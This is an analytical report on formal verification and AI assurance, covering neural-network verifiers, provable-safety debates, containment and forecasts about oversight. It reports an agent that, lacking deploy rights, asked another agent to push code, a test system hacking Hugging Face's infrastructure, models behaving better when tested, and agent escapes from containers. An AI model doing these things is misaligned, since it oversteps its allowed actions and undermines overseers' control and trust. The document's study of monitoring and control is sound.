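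The best available figure for the coverage gap is a guess by Keles (2026), who suggests in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that if AI has multiplied the amount of software by 10, it has perhaps multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by 1,000. Suppose the world previously had 1 billion lines of code, of which 100,000 (0.01%) had a proof. On Keles's numbers, it would now have 10 billion lines, of which 100 million (1%) had a proof. The verified share would have risen a hundredfold, but unverified code would still have grown from about 1 billion lines to 9.9 billion.

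Keles also counts every proof equally. Many of the new proofs probably establish only weak properties, such as the absence of crashes, so the amount of software proven functionally correct may have grown much less.

### Kleppmann's prediction a year later

On 8 December 2025, Kleppmann predicted in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream of software engineering "in the foreseeable future". He argued that proof was about to become vastly cheaper, that AI-written code would need it so that people could be sure the code worked without reviewing it, and that proof checkers would make up for the unreliability of language models.

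Kleppmann's forecast about the labor that proofs require has held up well. He gave seL4 as an example of how much labor proof took, at half a person-day per line of code. The xv6 proof took at most 204 person-days for 6,657 lines, or about 15 minutes per line, assuming eight-hour days. Kleppmann also wrote that a specialist still had to guide the AI, but he expected the process to become fully automated within a few years. Specialists still guided the work on xv6, liblzma and x86, so the prediction of full automation remains open.

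Kleppmann was too optimistic about proof checkers. He wrote that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. Rocq does reject invalid proofs, but it accepted the vacuous theorem about crashes in xv6 and would have accepted the extra axiom too. Kleppmann did expect the main challenge to move to specifications, as Tolmach and Klaus say it now has. He thought this would be manageable because writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof. He is probably right for an expert who reads the specification carefully, but even Kaashoek and Zeldovich missed the warning about their crash theorem until they asked an agent directly.

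Whether formal verification has become mainstream depends on what one counts. Keles thinks it has, citing a surge of new companies, interest from the leaders of popular AI coding tools, and work on C programs, hardware designs and the messaging app Signal. In a blog post summarised by Aktagon Signals, Ivan Gavran cites a large rise in web searches for formal methods over two years. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model formalise part of Anthropic's software in Lean, and that a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes.

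This is good evidence of interest, and of some use by companies that build AI or sell verification, but it doesn't show that ordinary software firms now prove their code. Cherny's experiment found bugs, but as Tolmach and Klaus point out, such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. Past formal methods took at least a year, and usually five or more, to go from a working tool to routine use, so most firms probably haven't changed their habits yet.

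Kleppmann expected culture to become the limiting factor once the technology worked. Keles worries more about what happens when the label "formally verified" becomes common. When proofs took years, readers could assume that a team had chosen a worthwhile property, because the team's reputation depended on the result and other experts reviewed it. Those checks do not scale to a thousand times as many proofs. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have proved and what they have assumed without proof.

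## Attempts to verify neural networks themselves

An AI model is also a program, but most of its behaviour comes from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Large models have billions of parameters, and nobody chose any of them for a reason that could go into a proof. Anyone trying to verify a network therefore has a finished program with no explanation of why it works, which is the hardest case for proof. Networks are easier to verify than ordinary code in one respect, because a tool can in principle settle any precise question about their outputs, as it can for circuits.

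### What the verifiers prove

Precise properties worth proving are hard to find, because no formula defines which pictures show a cat. Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines a network as locally robust around an input it classifies correctly if it gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε. For pictures, ε usually limits how much each pixel value may change. Local robustness matters because attackers can often make a network misread a picture with changes too small for a person to see.

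A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture of a cat consists of 3,072 values, each from 0 to 255. If each value can change by at most one, there are up to 3<sup>3072</sup> versions of the picture, or about 10<sup>1466</sup>, which is too many to test. But they all look the same to a person, and a proof that covers them doesn't apply to another photograph of the same cat.

Proofs can cover more when the inputs have a physical meaning. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, so engineers can state what the advice should be across a range of encounters.

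### A network with two neurons

A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and adds a constant. In a ReLU network, it outputs the result if that is positive and 0 if it isn't. Imagine a smoke alarm that takes one sensor reading x and sounds if y is above 0.5:

```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(x - 1)
y  = h1 - h2
```

For a reading of 1, h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and y is 1, so the alarm sounds. The engineer wants to know whether it would still sound if the reading were off by up to ε. Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, tracks ranges of values, much as Astrée does.

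Suppose ε is 0.2. Then x and h1 lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and h2 lies between 0 and 0.2. So y is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the alarm always sounds.

If ε is 0.4, h1 lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and h2 between 0 and 0.4. The method's lower bound on y is now 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the method can't prove that the alarm sounds, even though it always does. For y to be 0.2, x would have to be 0.6 for the first neuron and 1.4 for the second, and the intervals don't rule this out because they don't record that both neurons receive the same x.

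Verifiers have two main ways to recover what intervals lose.

- Branching splits the problem according to whether a neuron is on or off. If x is at most 1, h2 is 0 and y is at least 0.6. If x is between 1 and 1.4, h1 is at least 1 and h2 at most 0.4, so y is again at least 0.6. Both cases are above 0.5, which completes the proof.
- Linear bounds, the basis of a method called CROWN, keep track of x. When x is between 0.6 and 1.4, h2 never rises above the straight line 0.5x − 0.3. So y is at least x − (0.5x − 0.3), or 0.5x + 0.3, which is never below 0.6.

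If ε is 0.6, x can be 0.4. Then y is also 0.4 and the alarm does not go off. No sound method can prove the property in this case, and a good tool returns x = 0.4 as a counterexample.

### Why exact checking is hard

A network with n neurons has up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. Bounds usually eliminate most combinations, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit this result to the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, an early exact verifier. The proof turns a logical formula into a network, which can be done by using 0 for false and 1 for true.

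1. Give each clause of the formula a neuron. For "a or not b or c", use ReLU(b − a − c). It outputs 1 when a is 0, b is 1 and c is 0, the only combination that makes the clause false, and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s.
2. Add up these neurons to get the first output. It is 0 exactly when every clause is true.
3. The inputs might also be fractions. For each variable x, calculate ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Add these up to get the second output.
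4. Some input makes both outputs 0 exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula.

A tool that could quickly settle such questions for every network could therefore also solve satisfiability quickly. The problem is no harder than satisfiability, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

Practical networks are rarely this awkward. The contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) included 100 networks built in a similar way from formulas with up to 100 variables each. Four tools got all 100 right.

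### Precision against size

Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network, but they get looser with every layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced CROWN's bounds with interval bounds at some points inside two digit-recognition networks. The final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in the network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 in the one with six.

CROWN's bounds are much tighter but need far more memory, because the tool must store large tables relating the output to the inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a test network with about 1.07 billion weights, and the computation took 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or half that on each of two. The network had only one hidden layer and was built to measure memory use, so the result doesn't show that anyone can verify a useful model of that size.

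Branching can make up for loose bounds, but it takes time. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds first and branches only if they are inconclusive, processing thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. It returns no answer if it runs out of time.

### The record from 2017 to 2026

In 2017, checking one property of an ACAS Xu network took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. The 2026 competition gave each tool 116 seconds per property. Three tools settled all 186 cases, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

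Networks have also grown a great deal. The table gives the best result in 2026 on some of the benchmarks, except in the transformer row, which gives α,β-CROWN's result.

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
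| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases (94%). Vibecheck came a close second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, so AI has made the verifiers easier to write as well.

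These results require more trust than a proof in Lean or Rocq, because a competition tool only has to answer that a property holds, without producing a proof that a small checker could confirm. The organisers catch a false answer when another tool finds a counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample; the winner gave one. A tool called ACT answered "proved" for all 200 transformer cases, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a program that always gave that answer could have scored just as well. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, so the table uses the winner's figure of 123. The organisers aim to require proofs in the long term.

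Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round every number. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that this makes the verifiers' conclusions "completely irrelevant". That seems too harsh, since some tools widen their bounds to allow for rounding. But without that step, a proof doesn't strictly apply to the network people run.

Developers can train a network to make proof easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One benchmark used image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes. Of two networks tested with pixel values changing by up to 2/255 of their range, the one with the higher proven accuracy classified 84% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would stay correctly classified under any such change. At 8/255, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Ordinary classifiers get well over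 90% right. The seL4 team also changed its design to make proof easier, but its kernel still did its job. A classifier that is wrong 43% of the time is much less useful, so few developers would accept this loss of accuracy.

### Language models

One competition benchmark, safeNLP, uses networks that detect sentences a chatbot should handle carefully, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons then labels it. The verifier has to show that the classifier gives the right answer throughout a box, a range of values for each of the 30 numbers, that contains several paraphrases of a sentence. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in 662 (61%). Some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, because most points in the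 box don't. The proofs don't cover the language model, which is far larger than the classifier and could put a new paraphrase outside the box.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to check a whole language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They certified about 40% of their samples against perturbations of size ε = 0.002 to the numbers that represent each token. That is at most about 7% of the way to the nearest other token, so the certificates don't cover the replacement of even one word. An extensive search found no counterexamples, but the result is a strong test rather than a full proof, because the certificates depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety. OpenAI released this model in 2019, and seven years later the work is still a long way from proving anything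 a user would ask for.

Long inputs are a further difficulty. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain that verifying a model that reads sequences normally takes more computation as the input gets longer, while some attacks on language models work by filling a long prompt. For models that keep a fixed-size memory of what they have read, they found certificates that hold however long the text before a document is. But that text has to consist of repeated copies of one passage or draw on a fixed set of tokens, and in tests the certificates for the second case were useful mainly when the set contained a single token. Their trained models were also very small.

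### Whether the gap has widened

The largest version of the original 2017 Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had 213 million parameters. Leading labs no longer publish their parameter counts, but Kimi K2, a 2025 model with downloadable weights, has about 1 trillion. The ACAS Xu networks and VGG16, taken as the largest verified networks of their times, allow a rough comparison.

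| | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in a leading language model | 213 million | About 1 trillion |
| Parameters in the largest verified network | 13,000 | 138 million |
| Ratio | 16,000 | 7,200 |

On these figures, the absolute gap grew nearly 5,000-fold, while the ratio fell by more than half. The fall isn't reliable, because the ratio would be about 22,000, an increase, if the best unpublished models have 3 trillion parameters. The comparison also makes verification look more advanced than it is, because VGG16 is an old image classifier. The competition's small vision transformers are closer in design to a chatbot, and they have at most 76,000 parameters. Kimi K2 is about 13 million times as large as those transformers.

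Parameter count is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every VGG16 case but failed on more than a third of the transformer cases, although VGG16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters. Some VGG16 cases let only a single pixel change, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The way a network represents a function also matters. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks to make them harder to verify without changing their outputs.

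Parameter counts also don't measure how much a proof establishes. The ACAS Xu proofs cover whole ranges of encounters between aircraft, while the VGG16 proofs concern changes to 18 pictures, so in that respect the larger network has much less assurance than the smaller one had in 2017. Verified networks have grown about as fast as leading models, but the properties proved are no stronger, and leading models now do far more that someone might want to verify.

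### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does in the world, not just how it responds to small changes in input. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that provable safety was the only path to controllable general AI. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). As Hatfield-Dodds summarises it, the framework needs a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI safe according to both.

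An AI's actions can be checked without proving anything about its trillion parameters. Suppose an AI controls an electricity grid. Before each command takes effect, a small program could require a proof that, according to the world model, no power line will overload. If the AI can't supply one, the program blocks the command.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters overstate what it can do for AI. One objection is that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for the tools to verify usefully. The 2026 results support this, though the size limit matters less for a scheme like the grid example.

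The more serious complaint is about world models. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. A competition benchmark illustrates this on a tiny scale. The task is to prove that a network flying a drone always brings it back to a stable position. To make that possible, the designers replaced the physics of flight with a second small network, trained to approximate it. The two best tools settled all 80 cases, but a proof applies to a real drone only as far as the second network is accurate, and it does not cover a gust of wind that the model leaves out.

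Hatfield-Dodds would rather list possible threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem. But a formal world model has an advantage over a list, because its builders must state assumptions that other people can test.

DNA synthesis is the most disputed example. According to Hatfield-Dodds, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of human DNA does. Other sceptics add that a full answer could require simulating a human body cell by cell for years, starting from measurements that nobody can make. Even a perfect proof would apply only to a design, so someone would have to inspect each machine to confirm that it matched.

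Supporters of Dalrymple's framework reply that this objection applies to a stronger proposal than theirs. They want answers to narrower questions, such as whether a machine can ever make certain listed pathogens. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't support the boldest claims. A program that compares each order with a list is ordinary software, and people could prove it correct with existing methods, but it would let through a dangerous sequence that wasn't on the list. Narrowing the question makes the proof possible but gives up some of the protection, so the disagreement is about whether enough of the important dangers can be written as narrow questions. Stealing a password or making a known virus probably can be, but nobody has shown how to do it for persuading or deceiving people.

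A different proposal is to use AI to write verified software instead of building general-purpose AI. Hatfield-Dodds supports writing the software but doubts it can replace general AI. Explicit programs would perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and a simple loop is enough to turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent that carries them out.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

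ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began under Dalrymple's direction as an attempt to put ideas like his into practice. According to Ammann, its original aim in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical fields. One part was to develop the mathematical tools. Another would have paid a single new organisation to develop the machine learning, with a budget of £18 million according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). A third would have applied the results to physical systems, with numerical guarantees of safety.

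In an interview that ARIA (2025) published that November, the programme's director explained that it had called off its selection of a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. Ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that the programme expected to get many of the abilities it needed without developing them itself. It later cancelled the next round of funding for physical systems too, although existing projects could finish. Researchers on one of these projects had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of drug supply chains.

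The programme had also assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous AI off the open market, which would have given a restricted system with safety guarantees an obvious role. Ammann, now the programme's director, reports that this assumption turned out to be false.

Since May 2026 the programme has focused on open-source tools that let many AI agents produce verified software and hardware, and on using those tools for cybersecurity. Ammann reports that eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production-grade systems correct, which is close to the one use of formal verification that Hatfield-Dodds favoured. The projects range from protecting code on Android devices to containing AI agents. Containment avoids having to verify a network, because a proof that the surrounding software blocks every way out holds whatever the agent's parameters are. Containment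 would still depend on the hardware and on the people who decide what the agent may do.

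## What the record predicts for AI assurance

The history of formal verification supports a different forecast for each of three tasks: proving AI-written code correct, confining an AI inside verified software, and establishing how a model will behave. A simple growth model helps make these forecasts precise enough to test.

### A model of building and checking

Suppose developers make B changes to their software in the first year and checkers can examine C of them. If building grows at a yearly rate g and checking at a rate a, the checked share after t years is

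(C / B) × ((1 + a) / (1 + g))<sup>t</sup>

up to a limit of 100%. The unchecked share therefore rises whenever g is greater than a. In the example below, developers start with 1,000 changes a year and checkers with 900, g is 100% and a is 50%. The last column assumes that nobody may use a change until someone has checked it.

| Year | Changes built | Changes checked | Unchecked share, if release doesn't wait | Changes in the queue, if release waits |
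|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,350 | 33% | 750 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2,025 | 49% | 2,725 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 3,038 | 62% | 7,688 |

If builders release changes without waiting for them to be checked, most of the changes made in year 3 reach users unchecked. Waiting prevents this, but delays a change finished at the end of that year by about a year and a half. Builders would probably make fewer changes before the queue got that long, or lose customers to a rival who didn't wait, as happened under the Orange Book.

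In the model, each change is either checked or unchecked, but reviewers can also get through more changes by checking each one less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times.

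At the start, people had commented on 39% of pull requests. If each reviewer kept commenting at the same rate, the model predicts that this share would fall to 39% × 1.5 / 3.1, or 19%, and the actual figure was 21%. For human review of any kind, the model predicts a fall from 89% to 43%, but the share fell only to 68% because reviewers approved far more changes without comment. The share reviewed by an AI rose from 19% to 84%. Whether checking kept up at this company therefore depends on whether an approval without comment or an AI review counts as checking.

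### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic published a much larger figure for g on 2 November 2026, in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, or roughly a sixfold increase each year. If engineers had reviewed all their code in 2024 and could still read only as much as they did then, they would now review about 2% of what they produce.

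The figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A rise from 8 to 45 in one quarter would be extraordinary. The two figures may measure different things, since a few engineers running many agents could raise an average without changing the typical engineer's output.

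Lines of code are also a poor measure of capability. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about 4 times as much, and the company thought the real gain was somewhat lower.

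*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence. It followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. Lines of code rose far more than releases. For each measure, the table shows the implied share of output that checkers could cover if their capacity had not grown.

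| Measure of output | Growth | Share that unchanged checking would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, average code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 | 45 times | 2% |
| Anthropic, code per typical engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 13% |
| Anthropic, researchers' estimates of their own output | 4 times | 25% |
| GitHub developers, lines of code | 17.3 times | 6% |
| GitHub developers, releases | 1.3 times | 77% |

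The last two rows describe the same developers using the same tools, yet a reader might conclude from one that checking has collapsed and from the other that it needs to grow by less than a third. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces had risen, but that their total use had not. Measures of the work itself may be more useful than these figures. Anthropic has tried one such measure, and Campbell (2026) reports the result in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

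Releases probably grew so little partly because they wait for people. A blog post about the study, also called *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), fits its results to Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If AI makes a fraction P of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − P) + P / s) times as fast. The post estimates P at about 35%. With s at 45, the whole job is only 1.5 times as fast, and a larger s would barely raise that. The other 65% includes planning and meetings as well as review, so faster checking would remove only part of the limit.

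### AI-written software with clear specifications

Where a clear specification exists, the verified share of AI-written software should rise and proofs should arrive sooner. The closest precedents are the cryptographic routines in browsers and the arithmetic section of Intel's processors, where people could state exactly what the code or circuit had to compute. The xv6 kernel and the 123 libraries add evidence that AI can now do most of the proof work.

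This forecast covers the compression, parsing and cryptographic libraries that have a proof of functional correctness at the end of 2026. There is roughly a 70% chance that, by the end of 2028, most new releases of those libraries will have a valid proof within a month. New seL4 features waited between one and nine years. The 70% figure and the two below are judgements, not outputs of the growth model.

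New code should benefit most. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. If AI mostly adds new code, teams can write the specification alongside it. At Darlington and RATP, that was much easier than working backwards from a finished program.

The forecast would fail if requirements changed faster than people could restate them, or if large changes to a program still needed months of expert attention. The quick repairs to the xv6 proof probably followed mostly small changes. The measure to watch is the delay between a release and its proof, though benchmarks could give an earlier warning. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* says leading models still struggle with proof repair, invariants, long tasks and splitting up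 problems. Galois, which is developing its own benchmarks, wants the test problems kept secret because the proofs may otherwise be in a model's training data.

Even if the forecast is right, the amount of unverified software will probably grow, because most programs have no clear specification to verify them against.

### AI systems inside verified software

A kernel that keeps two programs apart does not get harder to verify when one of them becomes more capable. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code whether it confines a copy of Linux or a model with a trillion parameters. Similarly, CompCert used a small proved checker for register assignments, so the code that produced the assignments did not have to be verified. Assurance of this kind should therefore keep pace with AI.

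Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend surrounding a learned system with simpler "guards", some of them conventional programs with strong assurance, because they consider it infeasible to understand the system well enough to trust it directly. For example, if an AI sets the dose on a medicine pump, a few lines of verified code can block any dose above a fixed limit, however the AI arrived at it.

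But many guards need to perceive the world. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to locate them, and recognising vehicles is itself a job for machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different guards in layers. If the car's AI and a guard each miss a vehicle once in 1,000 times, and their misses are independent, both will miss it once in a million times. But if fog causes nearly all the misses in both, they will fail together almost once in 1,000 times.

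Errors in verified distributed systems clustered in the unproved code around the verified parts, and the same will probably happen in AI assurance. An incident at Anthropic shows how. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes an agent that investigated faults. It could read logs, write documents and post in company channels, but could not deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it messaged another agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human reviewer caught the request. A proof that the first agent couldn't deploy code would still have been valid, because it only sent a message it was allowed to send.

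We estimate a probability of about 85% that, through 2028, at least three-quarters of documented escapes from verified containers will go through permitted actions, unproved software or hardware, rather than through a violation of the proved property. This forecast can't be tested until enough agents run in such containers. The indicators to watch are investigators' reports on escapes and the number of agents running on a configuration that has a proof.

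Broad permissions could undo the advantage of confinement, even if the container has no bugs. An agent that is allowed to send email, spend money and edit any file can do a great deal of harm without escaping. A shift towards uses where every guard depends on machine learning could also undo the advantage.

### The behaviour of models

There is no agreed specification for an honest or harmless model, and the tools that verify neural networks prove only narrow properties of much smaller networks. Checking Darlington's finished software was very expensive, although it had only about 20,000 lines, and under the Orange Book, buyers chose weaker assurance over a long wait. Both cases suggest that assurance about the behaviour of models will fall further behind capability.

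There is about an 80% chance that, at the end of 2028, outside evaluators will still typically get less than a quarter of the interval between major releases to test a leading model before it goes on sale. The limited evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this forecast.

Taylor puts the interval between releases at about six months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would test models for up to 30 days before release, or about 16% of that interval. Companies would choose whether to submit their models. Blacker's evaluation took five years, long enough for ten new models to come out at six months per release.

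Taylor would rather measure during development than rely on a final test. Chip factories do this by checking a wafer after each step, so engineers learn which step failed while they can still act on it. If evaluators worked this way inside the labs, a short wait before release would matter less. This approach would also resemble the projects that developed proof and program together.

The evidence on staffing is thinner. Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing centre, says its team was small and lacked the funding and access to work alongside the labs. He says this has not changed, although the models have become much more capable. He gives no headcount or budget, and founders tend to think their agencies are underfunded. Published staff numbers for several years would be better evidence.

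Evidence on how quickly developers detect incidents is also limited. In summer 2026, during a test of its hacking ability, a system using OpenAI's models broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face found the intrusion and shut it down. According to Taylor, OpenAI took another five days to work out that its own test was responsible. Taylor mentions that systems from Anthropic and Meta also hacked outside systems during testing, but gives no delays for those. One case can't establish a typical delay, and published delays probably understate the problem because they exclude incidents that nobody has noticed.

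Developers may be slow to measure capability as well. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also tells investors that the data used to judge this arrive late, so the company might not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it happened (reported by Europa Press).

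None of these figures shows a widening gap, which would require comparable figures from an earlier year. The evidence is better that tests of capability are nearing the limit of what they can measure. Anthropic reports that the length of task a model can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. METR, which runs a benchmark of long tasks, found that Claude Mythos Preview was already "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. This is a limit on measuring ability, not direct evidence about behaviour.

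The forecast would be wrong if a government or a large buyer required developers to wait for assurance before release, and enforced the rule. Taylor thinks US government purchasing is the quickest way to do this, and cites FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic modules under which a government institute has validated products since 1995. He says it created a market for trustworthy modules, which the Orange Book failed to do for operating systems. But a cryptographic module has an exact specification, so FIPS 140 is a better precedent for AI-written software than for the behaviour of a model. The most direct indicator of whether the forecast holds is the number of days outsiders have to test a model, divided by the number of days since the developer's previous major release.

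### Why the analogy could mislead

People can estimate how often a model fails by giving it many tasks and counting the failures, without a full specification or a proof. If it fails none of n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a million uses as an example of what an assured system might have to achieve. Showing that would take about three million trials without a failure, or 50 minutes of testing with one trial per second on each of 1,000 copies of the model. Testing of this kind scales with computing power more easily than any proof method in the historical record did.

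Testing would take longer for agents and for the most critical uses. If each trial is an hour-long task, three million of them would keep the 1,000 copies busy for 125 days. For systems that control physical equipment, Bloomfield and Rushby give a typical requirement of less than one failure in a billion. Testing to that level would take 35 days even if each copy ran one trial per second. The estimate also holds only if the trials resemble real use. An attacker can search for the rare input that causes a failure, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

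Three million answers also need a judge, which in practice will be another model. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, doubling the number of trials makes up for it. But if it misses every failure of a certain kind, more trials won't help. Catalini and colleagues warned about this danger of shared blind spots.

AI code review gives some evidence of how serious this is. He et al. found that the share of changes developers later reversed stayed flat as AI took over much of the reviewing. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that this measure misses many defects. Clinton reports that the software company Intercom lets AI approve 19% of its pull requests, and that downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and automated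 review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

Catching a third of serious bugs is useful but may not be enough. If the number of serious bugs per line stayed constant, 45 times as much code with a third of those bugs removed would still cause 30 times as many incidents. The true multiple is probably much lower, because lines of code are a poor measure of useful output.

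Clinton says that Anthropic's review agents don't share blind spots because each has a narrow task and its own context. That probably helps, but agents built on the same model could still make the same mistakes. His team can check for this, because it tries to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers, and people re-examine a sample of automated approvals. If Anthropic published how many planted changes got through, outsiders could judge how much to trust an AI review, at least for the kinds of attack the team thought of.

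AI can also help invent better methods of oversight. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents looked for ways a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Scores ranged from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.
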